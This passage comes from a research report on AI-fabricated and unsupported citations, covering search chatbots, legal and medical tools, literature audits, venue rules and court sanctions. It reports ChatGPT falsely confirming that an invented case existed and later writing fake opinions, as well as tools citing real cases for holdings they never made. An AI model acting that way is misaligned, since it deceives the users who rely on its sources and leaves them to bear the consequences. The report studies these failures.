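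Support was much weaker. The researchers split a sample of answers into individual claims and had a language model compare each one with the pages involved. The citation next to a claim supported it only 30% to 46% of the time. A citation elsewhere in the answer supported some of the remaining claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. At least 15% had no support in any of the pages.

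Many of these faults are therefore missing or misplaced citations for claims that the search results supported. Hirsch and colleagues found a similar pattern inside AI-Q and MS-Agent. The claims with no support anywhere are more worrying because they were also less accurate. For ChatGPT, these claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

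These percentages depend on an automatic judge that the researchers validated on only 30 examples. The judge matched the majority human verdict 93% of the time, but the three human annotators agreed with one another only 78% of the time. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 study with similar findings. In that study of four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences.

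The donated chats also show that testing a model through its programming interface can give a misleading picture of the app. Grok cited 1.8% of its search results in the chats and 25.5% in the programming interface tests. The questions and model versions differed too, so the hidden instructions may not fully explain the difference. Still, an auditor who tested only the programming interface would not have known how rarely Grok's users saw a source.

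### Legal research tools

Lawyers can buy research tools that search a company's own database of cases and statutes. LexisNexis advertised its tool as providing "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested this claim on Lexis+ AI and on two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They wrote 202 legal questions and registered them publicly in advance, so that nobody could accuse them of picking questions the tools got wrong. In the spring of 2024 they pasted each question into the products by hand and graded the answers themselves.

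Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly supported answers to 65% of the questions, Westlaw to 41% and Practical Law to about 20%. What the researchers call hallucinations appeared in more than one in six answers from Lexis+ AI and from Practical Law, and in a third of Westlaw's. A fourth evaluator independently graded 48 of the answers and reached the same overall verdict on 85.4% of them.

These widely quoted rates cover errors of many kinds, not just fabricated references. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false, even with no citation, or if it was correct but cited a source that didn't support it. They don't give separate totals for nonexistent cases, but their examples suggest that these were uncommon. The paper prints ten of Westlaw's errors, and none involves a nonexistent case. In the closest example, the tool attributed a nonexistent paragraph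 to a real bankruptcy rule.

When the tools erred, they typically cited a real case for something it didn't decide. A Westlaw answer stated that the Supreme Court had established in *Robers v. United States* that taking back a loan's collateral counts as a return of part of the money, when the court had held the opposite. A Lexis+ AI answer described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the decision that struck it down. LexisNexis could call both citations hallucination-free, since the links work and the cases are real.

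Some of the differences between the tools come from their design. Practical Law searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, and 62% of its responses were refusals or lacked a citation. This kept its overall error rate down, but nearly half of its remaining answers were hallucinated. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to contain an error.

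Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product adds citations after writing the answer and suppresses any case that its database marks as bad law. If so, the safeguard against citing bad law removed the evidence that the statement was wrong. They had to guess at this from the outside. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to the product and granted it only after the researchers had published their first results.

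LexisNexis had released a second generation of its tool well before a journal published the study in 2025. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution for this reason, but also notes that a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel in April 2026. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reported that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often cite cases that "do not stand for the principles" they are cited for. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with the 2024 pattern.

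Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested Westlaw's and Lexis's tools for surveying the laws of all fifty states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%. The paper's counts imply that the correct answer was "no" for about 60% of the questions, so a program that always answered "no" would have done about as well. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often, with 596 false positives, and in one example it cited unrelated sections of Alaska's code as authority for a power the state doesn't have. Lexis's tool had the opposite problem, finding only 29% of the laws that existed.

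The test may be a little unfair to both products. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background from each question. The answer key, which government lawyers had compiled, also had gaps. Correcting it raised the score of the researchers' own system, STARA, from 83% to 92%, but they didn't make the same corrections for the commercial tools. The scores measure right and wrong answers, not how often the tools fabricated references or gave unsupported citations.

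The testing company Vals AI got a more favorable result. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT matched or beat human lawyers on the accuracy of legal research. The result doesn't cover Westlaw or Lexis, so it doesn't show whether either has improved since 2024.

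### Medical assistants

Rao and colleagues report that in a 2025 study using SourceCheckup, an automated system for auditing medical citations, only 40% to 70% of web addresses were valid when models answered without web access, while models with retrieval avoided inventing addresses. They see their own rates of invented addresses, 3% to 13%, as evidence that the problem is more widespread than that study suggested. The rate in the donated chats falls between theirs and SourceCheckup's for models with retrieval, and is closer to the latter, especially if many of the addresses that look invented are false alarms.

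A smaller study, *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (Kang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), compared a specialized medical assistant with general chatbots. The researchers asked five tools ten questions that parents often have about surgery for hypospadias, a birth defect of the penis. They used the free web versions on 6 April 2025 and requested sources every time. Two reviewers then searched for each reference in PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and a Chinese database.

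| Tool | References | Verifiable | Partly verifiable | Fabricated | Vague or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 47 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 39 | 4 | 2 | 13 | 20 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 33 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 21 |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 17 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 12 |

OpenEvidence, the medical assistant, fabricated no references. DeepSeek fabricated 13 of 39 (33%), but about half of the 39 were only general mentions of a guideline, which a reviewer can't look up. Of the 19 that named a particular work, 13 (68%) were fabricated. Gemini avoided fabrication mainly by naming hardly any specific works. The reviewers counted any reference they couldn't find as fabricated, so the 22 fabrications may include a few obscure but real articles.

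The study didn't check whether the real references supported the answers. Eight clinicians did review the answers for unsafe advice. OpenEvidence did worst, with five of the nine flags for severe errors, and DeepSeek had none. For example, OpenEvidence recommended routine hormone treatment before surgery for mild cases, but European guidelines reserve it for certain severe ones. Each tool answered only ten questions, so the safety ranking could easily change in a larger test, but the result shows that a tool can give dangerous advice even with a perfect bibliography.

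One of the less serious flags resembles an unsupported citation. OpenEvidence answered a question about the operation's success rate with a reoperation rate of 51.8%, but omitted that the figure came from complex repeat operations. The number is badly misleading for a parent whose child is about to have a first operation.

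## Audits of published papers and of screening by venues

Audits of published papers measure how many references invented by AI assistants get past authors, reviewers and editors. Researchers can either track down and confirm individual fabricated references, or count every reference that matches nothing in the databases and compare that count with the years before language models. For biomedical journals, the two methods give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20.

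### One reference at a time

Topaz, Roguin and colleagues published a large audit of the confirming kind in *The Lancet* in 2026. Topaz also led the test of 26 models described earlier. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the team scanned 2,471,758 papers, published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026, from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. They checked the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, the number that the PubMed index assigns to each article.

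CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the software worked:

1. It fetched the PubMed or Crossref record that belonged to the identifier and compared it with the reference.
2. It put the mismatches through a series of filters to remove harmless ones, such as abbreviated titles.
3. It searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If none of the four had the work, the software classed the reference as fabricated. If the work existed but had the wrong identifier, it recorded a reference error.

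The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one in 2,828 papers contained at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 among papers published from January 1 to mid-February 2026. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. The checker's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the references it flagged are probably real, far too few to account for the rise.

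The researchers could not determine who or what had produced the fabricated references. Some cases look like careless use of a chatbot, such as a 2025 paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 checked references were fabricated. Others look like the work of paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to people who need publications. For example, 11 papers in one surgical journal shared the same two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria.

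The audit probably missed most fabricated references because it relied on PubMed identifiers. A work that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's identifier. Fabricated references without an identifier were among the 23% of references (about 28.5 million) that the researchers left out.

A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suspects that authors rarely supply the identifiers for references, and that software at the publisher or the archive attaches them by looking for the closest match. This would explain how an invented paper acquires a real paper's identifier. The same reader described a 2025 materials science article, outside the audit's scope, with at least nine apparently fabricated references. A search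 for references listing both a "J. Doe" and a "J. Smith" as authors turned up more than 300 other suspicious articles, though nobody seems to have confirmed them.

Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out that the researchers also did not measure the audit's recall. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organization that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that they had validated the method on 500 records but had given too few details of how it worked.

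### Counting the excess

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four repositories. They searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1%. They then used a language model to discard entries that weren't academic works and repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched for the rest in Google Scholar. They did not try to decide which references were fabricated.

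Some real references fail every search because of typing errors, damaged text or gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of references with no match stayed fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose. They treat the earlier level as the normal error rate and anything above it as fabrication. Suppose 1.0% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.4% had none in 2025. Out of 100,000 references in 2025, 1,400 would have no match, and the researchers would attribute about 400 of those to language models but could not identify which ones.

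| Repository | Main subjects | Excess unmatched, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedical journals | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate of 146,932 fabricated references for all of 2025 is partly a projection, because it assumes that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year. The high SSRN rate is also based on the least data. Finding 767 fabricated references at a rate of 1.91% implies a total of only about 40,000 references that month, compared with around 3 million for PubMed Central.

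The method works only if ordinary failures stay constant. They might have increased if authors began citing more material that databases don't cover. A paper from August 2025 may also cite articles published that summer, which databases may not have added yet, while the works cited in a 2020 paper have had years to be added. The Google Scholar search should limit this problem but may not remove it. Ordinary failures may instead have decreased as software took over the formatting of bibliographies, in which case the method would underestimate the excess. The researchers also accepted a title as real if several papers cited it consistently, so a fabricated reference that other authors had copied could pass.

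The pattern of the excess does point to language models. On arXiv, fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had higher rates (a correlation of 0.44), as did individual papers with more of these signs. The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about when the *Lancet* audit found its sharpest increase. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 partly to the 100 to 200 days journals take to publish a submission. That can't explain the same delay on preprint servers, where papers appear within days. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later arrival of AI search and research agents, which assemble references automatically, may have mattered more.

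### Two estimates for the same archive

Both audits covered PubMed Central. Papers in Zhao's sample had about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% comes to roughly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That is about 27 times the rate in the *Lancet* audit, which found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025.

The missing identifiers could account for nearly all of this difference. If almost every fabricated reference lacked a PubMed identifier, about 1.2% of the references that Topaz and colleagues excluded would have to be fabricated to reach Zhao's rate. That is high but not implausible, because the excluded group would then include most references invented by models. The simplest way to find out would be to check a sample of the excluded references by hand, but nobody has done this. Until someone does, the *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum, and Zhao's estimate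 could be too high or too low.

In the audits, affected papers usually contain very few fabricated references. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of affected papers had one or two. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched grew by 0.1 points. Many authors probably take a handful of references suggested by a model and check only some of them. A few people submitting wholly machine-written papers would have produced the opposite pattern.

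Fabricated references are more common in papers by less experienced authors. On arXiv, senior authors on affected papers had published 62% less before 2023 than those on comparable papers, and small teams had higher rates of fabricated references than large ones. When the fabricated references named real people, those people had 69% more publications than authors named in comparable real references. This fits the explanation that models fill gaps with names that appear often in their training data.

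### Computer science conferences

In computer science, several groups have audited the same conferences and reached different figures. The estimates below are for papers from 2025.

| Audit | Venues | Papers affected | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | NeurIPS | 1.1% | At least one confirmed fabricated reference |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences | 1.61% | At least one reference whose title is wrong or untraceable |
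| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 2.59% | At least one untraceable work, or a similar work with two or more wrong details |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security | About 5% | At least two references to a nonexistent work or with largely wrong authors |

The GPTZero figure comes from the same scan as the 100 bad references used in an earlier test. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that GPTZero checked 4,841 of the conference's 5,290 accepted papers and found those references in 51 of them.

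In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from the three main conferences on language technology. They looked only at references that mentioned arXiv or one of those conferences, because they had complete lists of titles for these sources. Their software flagged references in 2,950 papers. They checked each paper's flagged references by hand, stopping once they found a fabricated one. They confirmed at least one fabricated reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. More than half of these papers came from EMNLP 2025, where 3.7% of papers were affected. The search would have missed fabricated references to books or medical journals, so Sakai and colleagues rightly call their result a lower bound.

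*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) gives the highest estimate, that about one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 has at least two "likely hallucinated" references. At NeurIPS, that would be around 260 papers in one year. Xu and colleagues found only 308 NeurIPS papers with at least one bad reference over six years.

Most of this gap probably comes from how the two programs handle author names. Xu's doesn't compare them, while Russinovich's counts a real title with invented authors as a failure, though that is strictly a record error.

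False alarms may also contribute. Russinovich and colleagues used RefChecker, which flagged half of the good references in Badalova and Mayr's test. Russinovich's team report that usually less than 1% of references failed, so their stricter definition must have removed nearly all such flags. But even a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would give two or more false flags to nearly 2% of papers with 40 good references.

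In Xu's data, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had a bad reference each year from 2020 to 2024, and the first three of those years largely predate ChatGPT. The 2020–2024 average of 0.89% is more than half of the 1.61% found in 2025. Xu and colleagues traced some of the older errors to copying. Seven papers, for example, cite the same wrong title, "Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matrix game". An audit that ignored the 2020–2024 baseline and attributed every untraceable reference in 2025 to AI would overstate AI's part by a factor of about two.

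### What 400 clean references rule out

Xu and colleagues rechecked 400 passed references and found no errors, but that sample is too small to measure recall. A short calculation gives the highest rate of missed references consistent with this result.

If a share *p* of the passed references is bad, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest rate that the sample is reasonably consistent with:

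(1 − *p*)^400 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.75%

The researchers found 739 invalid references, or 0.034% of the 2.2 million they extracted. The sample rules out only rates of missed references above about 0.75%, roughly 22 times the rate they measured. If 0.75% of all the references were invalid but missed, about 16,000 bad references would have passed, and the checker would have caught only about 4% of the invalid ones.

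The true recall is very probably much higher, given how well the same software did on model-generated references, but this sample is too small to establish that. Xu and colleagues chose its size for a margin of error of 5 percentage points, about 150 times the rate they were measuring. To show that the checker missed fewer bad references than it caught, they would have needed to find no errors in about 8,900 references. They acknowledge that missed references remain a limitation and describe their count as a likely lower bound.

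### From 17% to under 1%

An audit can also greatly overestimate the problem. *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) examined 5,514 references in 50 survey papers about language models and generative AI. Software looked up each identifier and, if that failed, searched for the title. It labeled a reference a "phantom" when the identifier did not resolve or the closest title was less than 50% similar. The paper reported 939 phantoms, or 17.0%, and warned that nearly one reference in five led nowhere.

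The paper's own breakdown undermined that warning. İlter attributed 737 of the 939 phantoms (78.5%) to text extraction that had garbled references to real papers. Another 154 had identifiers that didn't work, at least 33 of them probably because the software had cut the identifier short. That left 48 suspected fabrications, or 0.9% of all references. Yet İlter argued that 17% was probably too low, and that the true rate could be 26.7% if some of the 1,780 inconclusive references didn't exist either.

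Even the 48 references are only suspected fabrications. The software put them in that group because the closest title it found was less than 25% similar, which would also happen with a real work missing from the databases. İlter acknowledges that AI papers often cite technical reports, blogs and code that no database indexes.

The trend over time also suggests extraction errors, which would stay at about the same level from month to month. The phantom rate hardly changed between September 2024 and January 2026, which İlter interpreted as a stable level of decay, but every other audit that covered this period found a sharp increase. Subtracting a pre-2023 baseline, as Zhao and colleagues did, would have removed most of these errors.

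*Testing Our Foundations*, the audit of computing education, cleared most of the suspicious references by checking them by hand. The researchers first looked at 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 cases, the printed paper was correct and the publisher's data file was wrong, and another 188 references were acceptable variants. They then searched for 464 of the most suspicious references from the whole collection and confirmed 30 as fabricated, counting real titles with false authors. At the field's largest conference, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers were affected.

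Checking the references would have raised concerns even about the *Lancet* letter. Another reader told Retraction Watch that they clicked the journal's Google Scholar links for the letter's ten references and found no matching article for two of them.

### Moderation and peer review as filters

Moderators and automated tools screen manuscripts before they appear on arXiv. This screening isn't meant to check references, but it might stop fabricated ones by rejecting poor papers. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that by August 2025 the rate of fabricated references in them was 2.2%, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Fabricated references evidently tend to occur in papers with other faults.

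An estimated 78.8% of fabricated references still passed moderation. If both figures describe the same period, the moderators rejected about 6% of all submitted references and 21% of the fabricated ones. That is much better than rejecting papers at random, but far below the recall of most software built to detect fabricated references.

Journals did no better. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. This estimate may understate how many fabricated references journals caught, because a preprint that was rejected over its references and not accepted elsewhere never reached PubMed Central and wasn't counted. Some of the unmatched references were also real works, which authors had no reason to remove. But the other 14.7% can't all be credited to peer review,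 since authors may have found some of the errors themselves or cut the passages for other reasons.

A journal's standing offers limited protection against fabricated references. The top tenth of biomedical journals by impact had clearly lower rates than the rest, and the bottom tenth had clearly higher ones. Among the journals in between, rates varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

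Telling reviewers to look for fabricated references isn't enough. NeurIPS instructed its reviewers to flag them in 2025, according to a conference statement quoted in *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a critical blog post. The 100 references GPTZero flagged all came from papers that passed that review. Reviewers may have caught many others, but those wouldn't show up in an audit of accepted papers.

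### Rules at conferences and on arXiv

In 2026, several venues began checking references themselves and punishing authors for fabricated ones. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, treats fabricated references as a violation of its code of ethics and desk-rejects the paper (rejects it without further review). GPTZero told Fortune (2026) that ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions.

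ACL, the main conference on language technology, checked references at two stages in 2026. During review, reviewers reported many nonexistent references, and the organizers desk-rejected the papers containing them. A further check of the final versions of accepted papers found references to nonexistent works in more than 100 of them. Any that this check missed are now in print.

EMNLP, where Sakai and colleagues had found the highest rate, adopted stricter rules. According to GPTZero, which supplies the software, the conference checks every reference in every submission, and senior members of the program committee review the flagged references. A single reference they can't verify may lead to desk rejection, and all of the paper's authors may also be barred from submitting to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027.

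Under a rule like this, a fair outcome depends on the people who examine the flags. In Sakai's audit, software flagged at least one reference in 783 EMNLP 2025 papers, and people confirmed a fabricated one in 154. The other 629 papers would have been at risk if the organizers had trusted the software. Examining only papers with several flags reduces the work but misses most of the affected papers. The figures below cover all three conferences that Sakai and colleagues studied.

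| Papers that people examine | Number of papers | With a fabricated reference | Share of all 295 affected papers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more flags | 77 | 59 (77%) | 20% |
| Three or more flags | 168 | 96 (57%) | 33% |
| Two or more flags | 694 | 172 (25%) | 58% |
| Any flag | 2,950 | 295 (10%) | 100% |

Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties based on fabricated references alone, because an author can pick up a bad entry from Google Scholar, a reference manager or someone else's bibliography without using a chatbot. They would rather give authors a tool to check their own papers before submission.

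According to the NeurIPS statement, an author may know the right paper, give a model a partial description of it and ask for a formatted entry, which the model then gets wrong. The citing paper's argument may still be sound. A venue could allow for this by asking the author to supply the cited work, which someone who had read it could usually do within minutes but someone who had only copied the reference could not.

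arXiv has introduced a one-year ban for researchers who use fabricated references, which Badalova and Mayr cite as a sign that platforms are taking the problem more seriously. A ban may deter careless authors more than a rejection does, because many researchers in physics, mathematics and computing rely on arXiv to circulate their work. It also makes false accusations more costly, and arXiv receives far too many manuscripts for people to check every reference in them.

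### Publishers and papers already in print

When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers, partly because many of the papers were recent. Some publishers may also not have known about the fabricated references until the audit identified them.

Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it is investing in staff and technology to catch problematic references. It returns manuscripts with such references to their authors, and usually rejects them if the problematic references make up more than a small proportion of the bibliography or seriously affect the paper's integrity. PLOS was still exploring options for screening across all its journals. Elsevier, Wiley, Springer Nature, IEEE and Sage did not answer before the news embargo ended.

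Editors disagree about what to do with a published paper that contains a fabricated reference. In a commentary on the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of leading medical journals, argue for retracting any such paper, because authors are responsible for everything in it. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, would consider the reference's role in the paper. Topaz agrees with Resnik and thinks a correction is enough when one or two fabricated references have little bearing on the findings.

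The second position fits the evidence better. Since 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, automatic retraction would mostly remove papers whose data may be sound. But someone has to judge how much each reference matters, which wasn't part of the audit. Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University criticized it for giving a passing mention in an introduction the same weight as a reference that supports a central claim.

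Leaving the references in place can also mislead reference checkers through Google Scholar, where Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries for works that other papers cite but nobody can locate.

### What screening has achieved so far

No venue appears to have published data on whether its rules reduce the number of fabricated references, how many authors appealed, or how many appeals succeeded. The audits can't provide this information yet because most of the penalties took effect during 2026, while Xu's and Sakai's papers date from 2025 at the latest, Zhao's data end in August 2025, and the *Lancet* data end in February 2026. ACL's final check kept a known set of fabricated references from reaching print unnoticed, but that doesn't show how many remained.

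A useful test would run one checker on a conference's proceedings from before and after a rule took effect, and on those of a similar conference that had no such rule. Russinovich and colleagues spent about four cents per paper in one scan, so running the software on all 5,290 NeurIPS 2025 papers would cost roughly $210. Nearly all of the expense would be the time people spend examining the flags.

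A clear drop in a venue's count of fabricated references could have several causes. Authors may have started to read what they cite, or newer models may invent fewer references. Authors could also run a checker before submission and replace each flagged reference with a real paper that has a similar title. The count would then fall to zero, but the venue's papers would contain more unsupported citations than before.

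## Court cases, corporate reports and surveys of users

A judge can order a lawyer to explain how a false citation got into a brief, so court records contain unusually detailed accounts of what people do with AI output before they sign it. In several of the best-documented cases, the lawyer had used some kind of check, but it failed to catch the false citations.

### Asking the chatbot

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, two lawyers represented a client who was suing an airline over an injury. They said they used ChatGPT for research because their database subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that don't exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of court decisions. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, carried the names of three federal appeals judges and referred to some real cases.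 According to the law firm Proskauer, when ChatGPT was asked whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases.

The answer came from the same system that had invented the case, so it wasn't an independent check. Repeated questioning can reveal something about what a model has memorized, as Agrawal and colleagues found with GPT-4, but a single "yes" reveals much less. The reply also included a claim that anyone with full access to either database could have checked in a minute.

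When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the plaintiff's two lawyers filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the fake opinions even after the citations were questioned.

### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether such cases were a real problem. It had 2,334 entries by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). To qualify, a decision must discuss AI use more than in passing, and the court must normally have found or implied that a party relied on invented material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

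Two articles break down the kinds of error the courts found. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) gives rough counts from when the database had about 1,800 cases. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 individual errors.

| Type of error | Cases, of about 1,800 | Share of 3,609 errors |
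|---|---|---|
| Fabricated authority | about 1,500 | 53% |
| Misrepresented authority | about 750 | 26% |
| False quotation | about 500 | 20% |

The case counts add up to more than 1,800 because one filing can contain several types of error. In *Mata*, for example, Charlotin lists ten fabricated authorities, seven misrepresented ones and one false quotation.

Looking up each case would catch the fabricated authorities, which make up about half of the errors. String matching against the opinion would catch most false quotations. Somebody has to read the case to catch the remaining quarter, the misrepresented authorities. Their true share is probably higher, because they are harder to notice than invented cases.

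The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three further reasons why the database must miss many cases: many errors go unnoticed, judges don't mention all the errors they notice, and most US decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely appear in the databases researchers search. Charlotin's coverage is also best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

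In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally classed 64% of 100 British entries as involving people who represented themselves and 18% as involving lawyers. Lee, a barrister, warns that these figures don't establish which group makes more errors. That would require knowing how many filings each group prepared with AI, including the ones nobody challenged.

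The trend is uncertain too. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, but some decisions enter the database late. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, more than Robert's total for the fourth quarter so far. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, at least 33 of the new entries came from earlier quarters, and the latest counts will rise as Charlotin finds more cases. The fall from the first quarter to the third may well be real, but the much sharper drop in the fourth mostly reflects an unfinished quarter and late entries.

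### Other AI tools as the check

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal from 2025, a lawyer wrote the first drafts of the briefs and had ChatGPT improve them. According to *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* (Mixon, 2025), the lawyer then used Claude, Gemini and Grok to look for errors, and filed the briefs without reading the final text. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 case quotations were fabricated. The court fined the lawyer $10,000.

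Mixon, a managing attorney at the court, argues that the citations were correctly formatted and the tools could not detect that they were false. That is plausible, since models judge references poorly without looking them up, but Mixon doesn't report what the lawyer asked the tools to do or whether they searched. Agreement between models worked much better as a check in Naser's audit, where each model produced its references without access to the others' lists. In *Noland*, the other three models received text that already contained the false quotations.

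The opposing lawyers also missed the fabrications. They apparently learned of them only from the court's order, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison law library (2025). The judges found the appeal frivolous but declined to award those lawyers their fees.

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft that Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge then found seven quotations that either didn't appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. The clerk had done what a reference checker is supposed to do, but the lawyer left the corrections to the model that had made the mistakes.

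A chatbot can also introduce errors when it writes a citation for a real source. Blaze News describes a copyright lawsuit in which a lawyer for Anthropic had Claude create a citation for a real journal article, and Claude gave it a false title and false authors. This is strictly a record error, because the lawyer already had the right source. Retrieval would therefore not have helped, but comparing the finished citation with the article would have.

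### Briefs from legal research products

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a brief drafted with CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI assistant. A member of the lawyer's staff uploaded documents from the trial court, CoCounsel produced a first draft, and the lawyer spent six hours adding to it. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was still called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

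The authorities questioned were all genuine, but three quotations attributed to them did not appear in them. The brief also stated that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld that sentence. In another case the brief cited, the defendant had conceded the role that the brief claimed nobody had proved.

A tool that checks only whether cases exist would have passed all these citations. Exact matching would have flagged the three quotations, but not the reversed outcome in *Washington*. The lawyer admitted failing to verify the draft properly. The court removed the lawyer from the case, refused payment for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. The client, who had done nothing wrong in the appeal, had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs.

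It is hard to tell from the database whether products like CoCounsel are safer than ordinary chatbots. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers by October 2026. Only 117 name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers prepared with each tool, so these counts can't give an error rate. Lawyers may also be more willing to name a product their profession considers respectable.

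Some entries name several tools. Charlotin's entry for *Coomer v. Lindell* lists seven, including Westlaw's AI, Claude and Perplexity. It also lists four fabricated authorities, two false quotations and five misrepresented authorities, but doesn't attribute these errors to particular tools.

### Corrections that remove only the visible error

A brief in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law. Opposing counsel pointed them out within five days, and the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version the next day. According to Vice Chancellor Will's order (2026) in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the correction deleted the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for a principle about the financial interests of people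 who manage companies. *Perconti* concerns the personal use of corporate funds and doesn't contain that principle.

Deleting the quotation marks turned false quotations into unsupported citations. Exact matching could have caught the false quotations, but the unsupported citations are harder to detect because they contain no quoted text to match. The lawyer also insisted that the cited authorities were real and supported the argument, but a database lookup can confirm only the first of these claims.

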